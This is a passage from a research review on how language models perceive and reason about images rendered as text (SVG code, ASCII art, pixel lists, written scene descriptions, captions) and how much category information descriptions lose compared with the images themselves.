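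On the hard icons, all three models did better on questions about meaning than on questions about visible features, the opposite of what Qiu and colleagues found. Differences in the questions could explain this, since a model may need only a rough idea of an icon to choose its likely use from four options, but must follow every path correctly to count its parts.

Training models on vector graphics helps them read and write SVG. *UniSVG* (2025) reports that models trained further on 528,000 examples beat GPT-4V and Claude 3.7 on several such tasks. General-purpose models at that time evidently still had room to improve with the format.

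Language models have since become much better at drawing. Willison (2026), in *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and three GPT-5.6 models for an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle. Willison judged all of Astra's pelicans better than the best from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was still "pretty clearly a bunch of abstract shapes". But at reasoning settings below the highest, Astra did not reliably put the pelican's legs on both sides of the frame. This is one person's opinion of one prompt, though other work gives reason to expect this kind of error.

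*Render-in-the-Loop* (2026) calls the usual method "blind drawing" because the model writes the code without seeing the drawing in progress. A picture clearly shows which parts of a leg a bicycle frame hides, but a model working from code has to infer this from the order and positions of the shapes. Models also have difficulty checking finished drawings. In *SVGEval* (2026), models that accept images detected defects in SVG drawings with 69% to 89% accuracy. When rating the drawings, they made larger errors on spatial layout and structure than on appeal or meaning.

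Willison describes an experiment in which researchers strengthened a model's internal features for a cat, an owl, a lion or a unicorn. The SVG smiley face it drew changed to match, with triangular ears for the cat and a horn for the unicorn. Unlike a probe, this experiment shows that the model uses the feature when it writes the code.

### Grids of characters and lists of numbers

Pictures made of keyboard characters, known as ASCII art, are common on the internet, so language models' training data includes plenty of them. Early models still did poorly with them. *Text Speaks Louder than Vision* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues in which models scored 8% on reasoning about ASCII art, compared with 94% for people.

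*ASCIIBench* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of 5,135 pieces of ASCII art. Models had to choose what each piece showed from four options, and some were tested with both the text and an image of that text. GPT-4o did almost as well with the text (76% correct) as with the image (77%). The gap was larger for GPT-5-mini, which scored 77% with the image and 61% with the text, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 76% and 60%. Among models that received only text, GPT-3.5 scored 40% and the small Llama 3.1-8B scored 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

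All the pieces came from one public website, so a model may have known some of them from training. The researchers removed signatures and tags, which reduces the risk that words in the picture revealed the answer. They also limited answers to 50 tokens, which left little room to work through a grid row by row. The scores therefore reflect almost immediate answers and might be lower than if the models had had time to reason.

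Luo and colleagues also asked models to produce ASCII art, but it is hard to tell how well the models did. The researchers used CLIP to check whether drawings of the same thing resembled each other, and CLIP could hardly distinguish matching pairs from others. They blame both inconsistent drawings and CLIP's weakness with ASCII art, but the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

A list of pixel values should be harder still, because it does not show where the rows end. Eam and Skye (2026) tried this in *What Did Astra See?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, with a picture of the jack of spades from Wikipedia. They shrank it to 100 by 150 pixels, removed the part of the file that gives its dimensions, and wrote the colour values into a text file as 45,000 plain numbers in a row, three per pixel. They asked Astra to say what the file was, using only the tools needed to read it, without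 mentioning playing cards.

Astra recognised the numbers as image data. When asked what the image might be, Astra answered that it was a playing card, "probably the Jack of Spades". It mentioned a white background, black markings in the corners and a colourful design that repeats upside down in the lower half. It was more confident that the image was a playing card than it was about the rank and suit.

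A width of 100 is an easy guess, so Eam and Skye repeated the test with a version 94 pixels wide. Astra named the jack of spades again. Changing the width changes the sequence of numbers, so Astra can't simply have memorised the file. It probably worked out the width from repetition in the numbers, as a person could with the small rectangle above, but the test does not show its method.

This test consisted of a handful of trials with one very familiar picture, the jack of spades. It shows that a model can sometimes recognise a picture given only as text, without using a vision encoder. But Astra has also learned from images. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes it using a robot arm to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference image. Astra may well have learned what the card looks like from pictures, so the test is not evidence that a model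 can learn this from text.

### Imagining letters

All these tests give the model the whole picture in some written form. McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, instead gave models only instructions for building one. A typical item is to imagine a capital D, rotate it 90 degrees to the left and attach a capital J to the bottom. The result looks like an umbrella. The instructions do not describe the shape of a D or a J, so the model has to supply those shapes itself.

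Psychologists introduced this task in 1989, and many have treated it as a test of mental imagery. McCarty and Morales used 12 of the original items and wrote 48 new ones, which could not have been in the models' training data. They also tested 100 people, who listened to the instructions and were not allowed to draw. Raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it fitted the finished shape.

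People averaged 2.85. Gemini 3 Pro (3.65), GPT-5 (3.35) and o3-Pro (3.31) all scored significantly higher. The standard version of o3 averaged 3.13, but its lead over people was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Half of each score came from ratings by McCarty and Morales, who knew the intended answers. They added their own ratings because the other raters gave high marks to answers that just repeated the letters, such as "bd".

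GPT-5's average fell from 3.35 to 2.04 when the researchers set its reasoning to the minimum. Letting o3 generate an image at each step lowered its average to 2.77. Both results fit the idea that these models solve the task by reasoning in words, and McCarty and Morales suggest that language alone may be enough.

The evidence for that is weaker than it seems, because the models that beat people all accept images and could have learned the shapes of letters from them. The text-only Qwen 3 had the lowest score of any model, 1.58, but its vision-language relative, Qwen 3 VL, scored only 1.99, and the difference was not significant. Training on images was clearly not enough for success, but no text-only model in the study succeeded.

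People and models can also have similar average scores but solve the task differently. McCarty and Morales (2026) report in a later conference abstract, *Emergent Visual Mental Imagery in Large Language Models*, that people and models made very different mistakes on many items. People may not all use mental pictures either. One participant who reported having no mental imagery had the fifth-best score of the 100.

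### Finding the way around a described scene

*Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on written descriptions of streets, rooms, floor plans and robots handling objects. Its benchmark, SiT-Bench, has 3,892 questions in 17 subtasks. The descriptions are in ordinary language but include distances, angles and directions. In one subtask, the model reads what is visible in several directions from one spot and has to count the objects. To avoid counting an object twice, it must notice that a mixer in the middle of the north view may be the same one as at the left of the east view.

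Vision-language models wrote SiT-Bench's descriptions from images, along with many of its questions. The other questions came from existing visual tests. DeepSeek-R1 filtered out questions that were too easy or could not be answered from the description, and human experts reviewed the rest. SiT-Bench therefore tests how well a model can reason about a layout when the description contains the necessary facts. It does not test whether an ordinary description would contain them.

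People scored 74% overall, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 59%. Guessing would give 27%. The gap depends heavily on the subtask. Gemini did better than people at judging how the observer or an object had moved (93% against 83%) and about as well at taking another viewpoint, but much worse at mentally rotating shapes (45% against 68%). Both did poorly at turning a description into a map, where Gemini scored 8% and people 27%. Guo and colleagues tested these models before the release of Astra, so newer models may do better.

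The benchmark also compares text-only models with vision-language models from the same family. The table shows overall scores for two sizes of Qwen3, with and without reasoning before answering.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (text-only) | 34.7% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 38.7% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-8B (text-only) | 37.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.1% | 45.7% |

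Without reasoning, the vision-language versions score about four points higher, and Guo and colleagues conclude that training on images gives a language model a better grasp of space, even when it later receives only text. But the vision-language versions also had a lot of other training, and the researchers used a Qwen vision-language model to write some of the descriptions, which could favour related models.

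With reasoning, the advantage shrank to 1.4 points for the smaller pair and 0.6 for the larger one. Reasoning added about seven points to each text-only model, more than the images did. When allowed to reason, the text-only models could work out from the description much of what they had seemed to lack on these questions.

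## Classifying images from words alone

SiT-Bench excludes questions that its descriptions cannot answer. Ordinary captions and tags may lack the information a task needs, yet engineers often use them in place of images. *CaptionQA* (2025) notes that language models in search and recommendation systems commonly receive captions but not the pictures. Text-only classification is a simple way to measure how well text substitutes for an image, because each photograph has a known category and the answer is either right or wrong.

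### From image to description to category

The method has two steps. A describer φ turns an image x into a text s. A classifier f then receives s and nothing else, and predicts a category ŷ:

$$s = \varphi(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(s)$$

A person or a vision-language model first looks at the image and describes it. The classifier then works from the text alone, and can be either a language model that picks a name from a list or a small network trained on the embeddings of descriptions.

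Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Text-Only Remote Sensing Scene Classification via Semantic Proxy*, applied the method to aerial photographs. One of their photographs comes from AID, a collection with 30 categories, and shows an airport. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash described it as "an expansive airport facility" with a long terminal, aircraft parked at gates, taxiways and parts of runways. A text encoder turned that description into a vector of 768 numbers. A small network, trained on descriptions with known categories, then turned the vector into 30 scores, one for each category. The last step converts the scores z into probabilities:

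$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{30} e^{z_j}}$$

With invented scores of 6 for "airport" and 0 for each of the other 29 categories, the probability of "airport" would be 403/(403 + 29), or 93%. The system answers with the most probable category. This photograph was easy to classify because its description already contains the word "airport".

### Flickr tags in place of photographs

For image descriptions, Chen and colleagues used the tags that people had given ImageNet photographs on Flickr. They merged 103 ImageNet categories into 86 everyday ones, such as crab and necklace, and replaced the name of the right category with "[OMIT]" wherever it appeared in the tags. They then tested several systems on 2,500 items, removing one component at a time. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 1.2%.

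| System | Input | Labelled examples | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | Photograph | None | 90.1% |
| GPT-4 | Tags | 3 per category | 69.8% |
| GPT-4 | Tags | None | 43.1% |
| GPT-4 with invented category names | Tags | 3 per category | 37.0% |
| Embedding model and linear classifier | Tags | 3 per category | 45.0% |
| Pretrained image network and linear classifier | Photograph | 3 per category | 45.6% |
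| Untrained image network, trained on the examples only | Photograph | 3 per category | 0.8% |

Chen and colleagues emphasise the first two rows, where the language model reaches just over three quarters of the vision-language model's accuracy without receiving the photographs. But GPT-4 had 258 labelled examples in its prompt and GPT-4V had none, because the researchers ran into a limit on the number of images per prompt. When neither model had examples, GPT-4's accuracy was 43.1%, less than half of GPT-4V's 90.1%, and it was wrong nearly six times as often. Examples cut GPT-4's error rate from 56.9% to 30.2%. They might have helped GPT-4V too, although its error rate was already only 9.9%.

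The examples helped so much partly because tag lists for the same kind of thing are similar. In the test with invented names, a crab might be called a "blicket" (a made-up example), so GPT-4 could not use what it knew about crabs to interpret the label.

When GPT-4 could only match new tags to the most similar examples, it scored 37.0%, about thirty times the rate for guessing. It scored 43.1% with general knowledge but no examples, and did well only when it had both.

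Chen and colleagues used the embedding model to test performance without reasoning, and they conclude from its 45.0% that reasoning matters about as much as knowledge and examples do. This conclusion is less convincing because the model that replaced GPT-4 was different and much simpler, so it could have done worse for other reasons. The image network is also far smaller than GPT-4V and learned from much less data, as the researchers acknowledge, so its 45.6% is weak evidence of how well vision can do without language.

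Flickr tags also vary in how much they reveal about a photograph. One picture of a pepper had only the tag "25+faves", which doesn't help identify the object. A picture of a guinea pig had the tags "cavy", which is another name for the animal, and "pocket pet", and both remain after "guinea pig" is removed. In the tags for a picture of a crab, "stone crab" becomes "stone [OMIT]", which is close to a fill-in-the-blank question. The people who wrote the tags had seen the photographs and often knew what they were photographing. Some of GPT-4's correct answers therefore depended on a person who had already recognised the object and named it in other words.

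### Aerial photographs described by models

Ma and colleagues used vision-language models to describe every photograph in the same way. They tested three collections: UC Merced (2,100 photographs in 21 categories), AID (10,000 in 30) and NWPU-RESISC45 (31,500 in 45). The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters and a LLaVA-OneVision model with 0.5 billion. None received the right answer or a list of categories.

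The table shows error rates for descriptions written as a single paragraph. The last column gives the error rate of DINOv3, a large pretrained vision network that the researchers adapted to the same task and gave the photographs.

| Collection (share used for training) | LLaVA's text | Qwen's text | Gemini's text | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC Merced (50%) | 9.7% | 18.6% | 3.8% | 0.9% |
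| AID (50%) | 8.0% | 11.5% | 4.8% | 1.4% |
| NWPU-RESISC45 (20%) | 14.5% | 24.7% | 9.9% | 4.1% |

With Gemini, the text classifier was 95.18% accurate on AID and 90.08% accurate on NWPU-RESISC45, compared with 98.62% and 95.89% for the vision network. Although these accuracies are close, the text classifier made 3.5 times as many errors on AID, getting about 241 of the 5,000 test photographs wrong while the vision network got about 69 wrong. On NWPU-RESISC45, it made 2.4 times as many errors.

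Ma and colleagues note that the accuracy gap is widest on NWPU-RESISC45, and suggest that text loses more fine visual detail when there are more categories and more variety within each. That may be true, but the vision network also found this collection the hardest, and the ratio of text errors to vision errors is lower there than on the other two collections.

The same text classifier produced all the results from descriptions, so the differences between the models that wrote them come from the descriptions themselves. Larger models did not reliably write better descriptions, as LLaVA beat Qwen2.5-VL in every comparison with only a sixth as many parameters. Qwen described three parked aeroplanes in one photograph as flying, but a single example cannot explain the whole difference.

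The researchers also tried a structured prompt, which asked for the whole scene, then the objects in it, then what the place is used for. The single-paragraph prompt did better in all 18 comparisons, by 0.4 to 7.7 points. Ma and colleagues suggest that flowing descriptions suit general-purpose text encoders better.

### Changing the describer

A classifier trained on one model's descriptions did much worse on another's. When trained on Gemini's descriptions of half of AID, the classifier got 95.2% right if Gemini had also described the test photographs. Its accuracy fell to 78.8% on LLaVA's descriptions and 78.4% on Qwen's.

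Weaker descriptions explain only part of this drop. A classifier trained and tested on Qwen's descriptions scored 88.5%, ten points more than the classifier trained on Gemini's descriptions scored on Qwen's. Accuracy also suffered when the test descriptions were better than the training ones: the classifier trained on LLaVA's descriptions scored 80.6% on Gemini's, which contain enough information for about 95% accuracy.

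Vision-language models write captions in distinctive ways. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a text classifier to tell which of four models had written a caption, and it was right 99.5% of the time. In tests with three of the models, its accuracy stayed above 90% after another model had paraphrased the captions, and it scored 93% on keywords alone. The models' captions evidently differ in content as well as phrasing. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's captions often mentioned the lighting, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's often mentioned the camera angle.

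A classifier trained on one describer's text can exploit such habits, even consistent mistakes. If a describer always called a certain kind of factory a warehouse, the classifier would learn that "warehouse" means factory, and would then misclassify a different describer's warehouses.

*GeoVision Labeler* (Hacheme, Tadesse et al., 2025) did not use this training. A vision-language model described each aerial photograph, and a language model picked the category from a list. Its lowest error rate on UC Merced was 28.6% (71.4% accuracy), compared with 3.8% for the trained classifier that used Gemini's descriptions. It also used weaker models to write the descriptions, so training cannot explain the whole difference. The result is still consistent with the Flickr experiment, where three examples per category made GPT-4 far more accurate.

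Hacheme and colleagues also tried giving the describer the list of 21 categories. When Kosmos 2 wrote the descriptions and GPT-4o classified them, accuracy fell from 71.0% to 51.7%, even though the list shows which differences matter. The researchers think the long list made the descriptions less informative. With Llama 3.2 as the describer, the list made almost no difference. When the language model gave an answer that was not on the list, CLIP classified the photograph directly, so the system was not completely text-only.

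### How much the describer has already decided

A describer that writes "this is an airport" has already classified the image. Ma and colleagues withheld the category list from their describers, but the single-paragraph prompt encouraged them to state the overall type of scene. The paper prints 18 descriptions, six for each of three photographs, and 16 of them contain the name of the right category. The other two, both Gemini's descriptions of a photograph in the "airplane" category, mention "aircraft" and suggest that the scene is an airport, which is a different category in the same collection.

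Three photographs are too few to estimate how often this happens, and it is hard to describe an airport naturally without using the word. But because it does happen, the high scores mainly show that a vision-language model can recognise and name a type of place. They are weaker evidence that a text classifier can work out the type from a description of its buildings and roads.

One check is to have a vision-language model classify the photographs itself. In *RSJEV*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to do this on the same three collections. The table compares its accuracy with the text classifier's when both were trained on the same share of each collection.

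| Collection (share used for training) | Qwen3-VL, from photographs | Text classifier, from Gemini's descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| UC Merced (50%) | 95.8% | 96.2% |
| AID (20%) | 95.7% | 94.0% |
| NWPU-RESISC45 (20%) | 92.9% | 90.1% |

The two methods use different vision-language models, so the table does not isolate what is lost by converting images to text. The scores are still close, as expected if Gemini did most of the recognition before the text classifier received any input.

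Another check is to remove category names from the descriptions. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL to describe features such as colour, shape, texture and parts without naming the object. A program then replaced any remaining category names, and the names of broader groups, with a phrase such as "the object". The researchers generated five descriptions of each image, trained RoBERTa to classify them and averaged its scores over the five.

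A text classifier doesn't need the category's name to do well. The system got 96.4% right on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, 81.1% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred, and 93.7% on Food-101, a collection of photographs of 101 dishes. It did less well on 200 species of bird (76.9%), where small details matter more.

Even with the name deleted, however, the describer's guess may still influence the description. A model that recognises a dish as paella might mention saffron, prawns and a wide pan partly because paella usually has them, and the program would remove only the word "paella". The main results also include no scores for uncensored descriptions, so they don't show how much the names would have helped.

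### When text beat the image classifier

In *Reading Is Believing*, Udo and Koshinaka (2024) found that text worked better than image networks for classifying social media photographs of disasters. They trained BERT to classify descriptions of the photographs from four describers, and compared it with four networks trained on the photographs themselves. One task was to choose among seven categories (types of disaster, such as floods and earthquakes, plus "not disaster"), and the other was to rate the damage on three levels. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five runs.

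| Input to the classifier | Type of disaster | Severity of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs (best image network) | 84.2% | 79.0% |
| Captions from a small, older captioner | 42.4% | 55.1% |
| BLIP captions | 70.6% | 72.5% |
| BLIP-2 captions | 78.1% | 76.8% |
| CLIP Interrogator text | 85.1% | 79.9% |

The winning margin on disaster type was 0.9 points, or about 28 of the 3,213 test photographs. The error rates were 14.9% and 15.8%.

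The best result used descriptions from CLIP Interrogator, a tool that produces prompts for image generators. It starts with a caption from BLIP, then uses CLIP to search a list of about 100,000 phrases for those that best match the photograph. For a picture of a rough sea during a hurricane, it added "stormy seas", "towering waves" and many similar phrases, and BERT correctly chose "hurricane". BLIP's caption alone mentioned an oil rig on a foggy day, which led BERT to choose "not disaster", the same mistake the best image network made.

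CLIP Interrogator adds phrases that CLIP places close to the photograph, so the full list is a rough written copy of CLIP's embedding of it. The text classifier may have won because CLIP, a stronger vision model, had already processed the photograph. A classifier trained directly on CLIP's image embeddings would have tested this, but the study did not include one. The result shows that text can preserve enough of a good vision model's output to compete with a weaker one, not that words contain more information than the photograph.

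Text and image classifiers also made partly different mistakes. Udo and Koshinaka took a weighted average of the probabilities from the best image network and BERT, and with suitable weights it did better than either alone. This worked with both BLIP-2 and CLIP Interrogator.

### Four scores on the same thousand categories

Several studies have used ImageNet's full set of 1,000 categories, which makes it easier to see why results vary so much. *TextTeacher* (Nauen, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) tested how much information short captions contain about an image's category. The model CoCa wrote one caption per image, averaging about 13 words. The researchers turned the captions into embeddings with BERT and trained a single linear layer to predict the category. This classifier was right about 53% of the time. Standard vision networks trained on the images in the same study scored between 75%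 and 82%, so the caption classifier made about 1.9 to 2.6 times as many errors.

In *Seeing in Words*, Saifullah, Wen and colleagues (2023) had found an even lower score with captions from BLIP. They then adjusted the captioner's input so that the captions would help a classifier choose the right category.

| Text for each image | Study | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary BLIP caption | Saifullah and colleagues | 42.8% |
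| One ordinary CoCa caption | Nauen and colleagues | 53.1% |
| Words optimised for classification | Saifullah and colleagues | 68.9% |
| Three descriptions from Qwen3-VL | Cagliyan and colleagues | 73.9% |

Training turned the describer into a classifier that gave its answers in words, and the optimised text was barely readable. For a photograph labelled "trombone", the ordinary caption mentioned a group of children sitting in front of a bass, while the optimised text was little more than "musician" and "trombone" repeated.

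The highest score came from readable text. Cagliyan and colleagues used a newer, larger describer, asked it for visual details, gave the classifier three descriptions per image and trained most of the text encoder as well as the final layer. Any of these changes could have helped, but the experiments don't test them separately. The paper is also unclear about whether they removed category names from the ImageNet descriptions, as they did for the other collections.

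An ordinary caption is at a disadvantage because its writer doesn't know which part of the picture will matter. A caption about children and a bass reasonably summarizes the trombone photograph but leaves out the trombone, the one object that ImageNet's label refers to. A classifier that receives only the caption can at best guess that the picture contains one.

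## What a description leaves out

The missing trombone illustrates a general limit on text-only classification. A theorem from information theory defines this limit precisely, and several recent studies have measured how much information descriptions lose in practice.

### A limit on every description

The theorem is the data processing inequality. Let Y be the category of an image, X the image itself and S its description. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the category in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options. H(Y | S) is the average uncertainty that remains once the reader has the description. The difference is the information that the description carries about the category:

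$$I(Y;S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid S)$$

If the describer learns about the category only from the image, then

$$I(Y;S) \le I(Y;X)$$

A description of an image cannot carry more information about the image's category than the image itself does, but it can carry as much. For example, a list of every pixel value loses nothing, and a single word is enough if it always gives the right category.

Some descriptions, such as Flickr tags, can break the condition because they include facts that the photographer knew but the picture does not show. A describer's general knowledge does not break it, because someone who knows what Siamese cats look like still knows nothing about a particular photograph before receiving it.

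The inequality concerns the information available to a classifier, but a real classifier may use much less than is available. This is why Udo and Koshinaka's text classifier could beat image networks on disaster photographs. The inequality also doesn't predict the size of the loss, which depends on the task.

### Species and breeds

The Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset contains photographs of 12 cat breeds and 25 dog breeds. If all 37 breeds were equally common and every description gave only the species, a reader would always get the species right but could do no better on the breed than guess one cat breed for every cat and one dog breed for every dog. Those guesses would be right for 2 photographs in 37, or 5.4%.

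Identifying one of 37 equally common breeds takes log₂ 37, or about 5.2 bits. The species supplies

$$-\frac{12}{37}\log_2\frac{12}{37} - \frac{25}{37}\log_2\frac{25}{37} \approx 0.9 \text{ bits}$$

The other 4.3 bits are missing, although every description is true.

Real captions usually contain more than the species. In *Cross-modal Identity Mapping*, Jia, Dong and colleagues (2026) had three vision-language models caption the dataset's 7,349 photographs. A language model then checked whether each caption gave the right species and breed.

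| Captioner | Species correct | Breed correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100% | 40.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 100% | 19.3% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 99.98% | 15.1% |

The breed scores probably exaggerate the loss. The researchers told the captioners to describe what they saw "without speculation", which discourages a model from naming a breed when it is only fairly sure. They also counted a breed only if the caption named it. A caption that described a cream coat, a dark face and blue eyes would fail without the word "Siamese", though many readers could work out the breed.

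Models from the same families do much better when asked for the breed. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions about Stanford Dogs, a collection of dog breed photographs. Qwen3-VL answered 96% correctly and InternVL3 92%. Choosing from a list is easier than naming the breed unprompted, and the two datasets differ, but the models can evidently distinguish many breeds that their captions don't name.

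### Fifty questions about one caption

A caption may be adequate for some purposes and useless for others, so a single classification task shows only part of what it loses. *CaptionQA* tests captions more broadly, with 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images, or about 50 per image. A vision-language model describes each image without knowing the questions, and Qwen2.5-72B answers them from the description alone. The vision-language model also answers the questions directly from the image.

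The images come from four domains: everyday photographs, documents, online shopping pages and scenes for robots. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when a description replaced the image.

| Model | Photographs | Documents | Shopping | Robot scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 13.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.4 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 4.9 | 17.0 |
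| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 34.1 | 28.7 | 25.0 | 41.8 |

GPT-5 answered about 98% of questions correctly with the images, while answers based on its descriptions were right about 89% of the time. A model that answers questions about images well may still describe them poorly. LLaVA-OneVision was only about 9 points behind GPT-5 when both had the images, but answers based on its descriptions were 32 points less accurate than those based on GPT-5's.

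Results also varied by type of question. On everyday photographs, answers based on descriptions scored about 88% on the type of scene but only 45% on distances. These figures are averages over the tested models and include partial credit when the reader says the description does not contain the answer. In robot scenes, answers scored 83% on questions about the activity or task and 65% on those about the objects' properties and positions.

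One of the hardest questions was whether the canopy above a scooter was open or closed. It was open, but no model's description led the reader to the right answer. A writer has little reason to mention that a canopy is open, and a reader can't guess it as easily as the colour of a banana.

Most of the reader's failures to answer correctly came from details the descriptions omitted rather than from false statements. With GPT-5's descriptions of everyday photographs, the reader was right on 87% of questions, declined to answer 10% and was wrong on about 4%. With LLaVA-OneVision's, it was right on 58%, declined 40% and was wrong on 2%.

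Descriptions can omit whole objects too. *Vision-Free Retrieval* (Ntinou, Xenos and colleagues, 2025) presents an image search system that stores only text. A vision-language model wrote a detailed description of each picture, followed by a list of its objects and their attributes. The researchers compared this text with the labels in COCO, a collection of photographs in which people have marked 80 kinds of object, and found a 69% match. The real coverage is probably higher, because they counted only exact names and did not match "a man", for example, with COCO's "person".

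The search system worked well despite the omissions. On a standard test, its first result was the right picture for 79.2% of queries, compared with 79.5% for an image-based OpenCLIP model with about eight times as many parameters (not counting the model that wrote the descriptions). The queries were themselves captions, so they mostly mentioned the kinds of things that descriptions include.

### Where a detail goes missing

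A description can fail a reader because the describer did not perceive a detail, perceived it but did not mention it, or mentioned it in a form the reader could not use. Each failure needs a different remedy, and only better vision helps with the first.

GPT-5's results suggest that omission was its main problem on *CaptionQA*. It could answer nearly all the questions from the images, so it could perceive most of what its descriptions left out, at least when asked about it. The reader, Qwen2.5-72B, probably didn't cause many of the errors, because it was only slightly less accurate than GPT-5 when both read the same descriptions.

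However, the benchmark probably underestimates perception failures. GPT-5 helped write the questions, and a question passed the automatic check only if GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both gave the expected answer from the image. People reviewed the rest and discarded some. This process tends to remove questions about details that the strongest models can't perceive.

A study of shapes gives the opposite result. Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025), in *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, showed models four panels and asked which of the last three contained the same shape as the first. Most of the shapes were irregular outlines with no obvious name, which a program had extracted from photographs. In a second version, a model described each panel separately and another model chose the match from the descriptions alone. The table shows Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on the irregular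 shapes, where guessing would give 33%.

| What changed between panels | From the image | From descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (white shapes on black) | 100% | 97% |
| Orientation | 98% | 91% |
| Orientation and colours | 90% | 84% |
| Textures | 78% | 80% |
| Orientation and textures | 58% | 68% |

People scored 100% on every version, as did a small network trained for the task, so the images contained all the necessary information. With plain shapes, Gemini scored a few points lower from descriptions than from the image. With textured shapes, it did no better from the image than from descriptions, and when the shapes were also rotated, it scored ten points lower from the image. If Gemini had perceived those shapes clearly and words had failed to convey them, it should have scored much higher from the image.

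GPT-4o showed nearly the same pattern, scoring 1 to 4 points lower with descriptions than with the image in all nine versions of the test. Describing one panel at a time might have helped Gemini separate the shape from its texture, but the study did not test this.

Eppel and colleagues conclude that the models' internal representations contain little more relevant detail about a shape than their descriptions do. The results don't fully support this, because a model might encode details that it can't use in its answers or descriptions. A description also only had to distinguish the right shape from two others, so "long and jagged" might be enough without specifying the outline.

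Some evidence suggests that models encode details they fail to use. When the researchers matched textured, rotated shapes by comparing CLIP's image embeddings directly, accuracy was 40%. A network trained to extract shape information from the same embeddings reached 80%. The embeddings therefore contained much more information about shape than the direct comparison revealed, though less than people could get from the images.

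Similar losses occur between the vision encoder and the answer. In *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), Chandhok, Fan and colleagues looked for them by training probes on the outputs of the encoder, the connector and the language model, then comparing the probes' results with the model's own answers. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that vectors inside the language model contain enough visual information to outline objects and match them across images, even though such models do poorly on tests that depend on vision. However, *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) points out that differences in what probes recover from successive layers don't measure how much information the model has lost.

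*A failure of Imagination* gives the clearest example of models failing to use a complete description. They could count the shapes in a drawing but did badly when given a program that specified every line of it. Singh, He and Linzen deliberately chose vision-language models that did better with the drawing, so the result shows that such failures happen but not how common they are. Ma and colleagues' classifiers also had trouble interpreting descriptions, since their accuracy fell when a different model wrote the descriptions.

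### Details that resist words

Texture is harder to put into words than colour. On *CaptionQA*'s everyday photographs, descriptions scored about 75% for colour and size but 55% for texture and material. Weak perception explains some of the gap. Eppel and colleagues tested whether models could match flat textures across different shapes and backgrounds. GPT-4o scored 88%, compared with people's 98%. With realistic materials on three-dimensional objects, GPT-4o scored 91% and people 93%. The best models could therefore recognise materials nearly as well as people, and they perceived more than a phrase like "rough stone" conveys. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 62% on the materials, so a poor description from that model could just as easily reflect poor perception.

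Pixels are often not enough to convey exact shape either. Yu and colleagues asked InternVL3 about the visible features of birds in photographs. It averaged 71% on bill length and 50% on patterns, but 31% on shapes and 10% on tail shape. Part of the difficulty may be vocabulary, because a model and the people who labelled the photographs can disagree about whether a tail is "rounded" or "fan-shaped".

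Ordinary descriptions are vague about scale and layout. A caption might put a chair "near" a table, which does not help a robot determine whether it can fit between them. In *CaptionQA*, descriptions of photographs scored 45% on distances, 52% on the direction objects face, and 58% on their relative positions. Descriptions of documents scored 79% on content but 65% on structure, and no model's description led to the right answer about where a set of numbers stood in relation to the rows of a figure. The benchmark does not report results from the images for each type of question, but GPT-5 scored 98% overall when given the images, which suggests that it could perceive most of the layout it failed to describe.

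Small differences between categories cause problems at every stage. When Yu and colleagues tested InternVL3 on photographs of birds, it correctly answered 99.8% of multiple-choice questions about the broad class of animal, such as bird or insect. Its accuracy fell to 90.8% when distinguishing genera and to 61.2% when distinguishing species within a genus. On true-or-false questions about species, where guessing gives 50%, it scored 62.5%. If InternVL3 captioned one of these birds without naming the species, the omission would more likely come from a failure to recognize the species than from the limits of language.

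Yet a model's vision encoder may capture the difference even when the model can't name the bird. A linear classifier trained on visual features from vision-language models identified 91.7% of the birds in the same collection, close to the 93.1% of a network designed for such tasks. On MTARSI, a collection of remote sensing images, a classifier trained on Qwen3-VL's visual features was right 96% of the time, while the model itself answered 71% of multiple-choice questions correctly. Part of the classifiers' advantage is that they learned from labelled examples which name goes with which appearance.

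In *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026) made a comparison without that advantage. They gave models photographs of pets, flowers, food and other objects, with five possible names for each. The vision-language model Molmo averaged 68.4%, while the CLIP model that supplies its vision encoder scored 86.7% by matching photographs to names. Even the best of the 15 vision-language models was 4.6 points behind its own CLIP model.

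Their other experiments suggest that the language model is part of the problem. Replacing LLaVA's language model with a stronger one raised accuracy on these tasks by 7.5 points on average, compared with 4.5 for a better vision encoder in models that had first trained on captions. Recognising a flower depends partly on knowing what its name refers to, and a stronger language model may have more of that knowledge.

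### Longer descriptions and known questions

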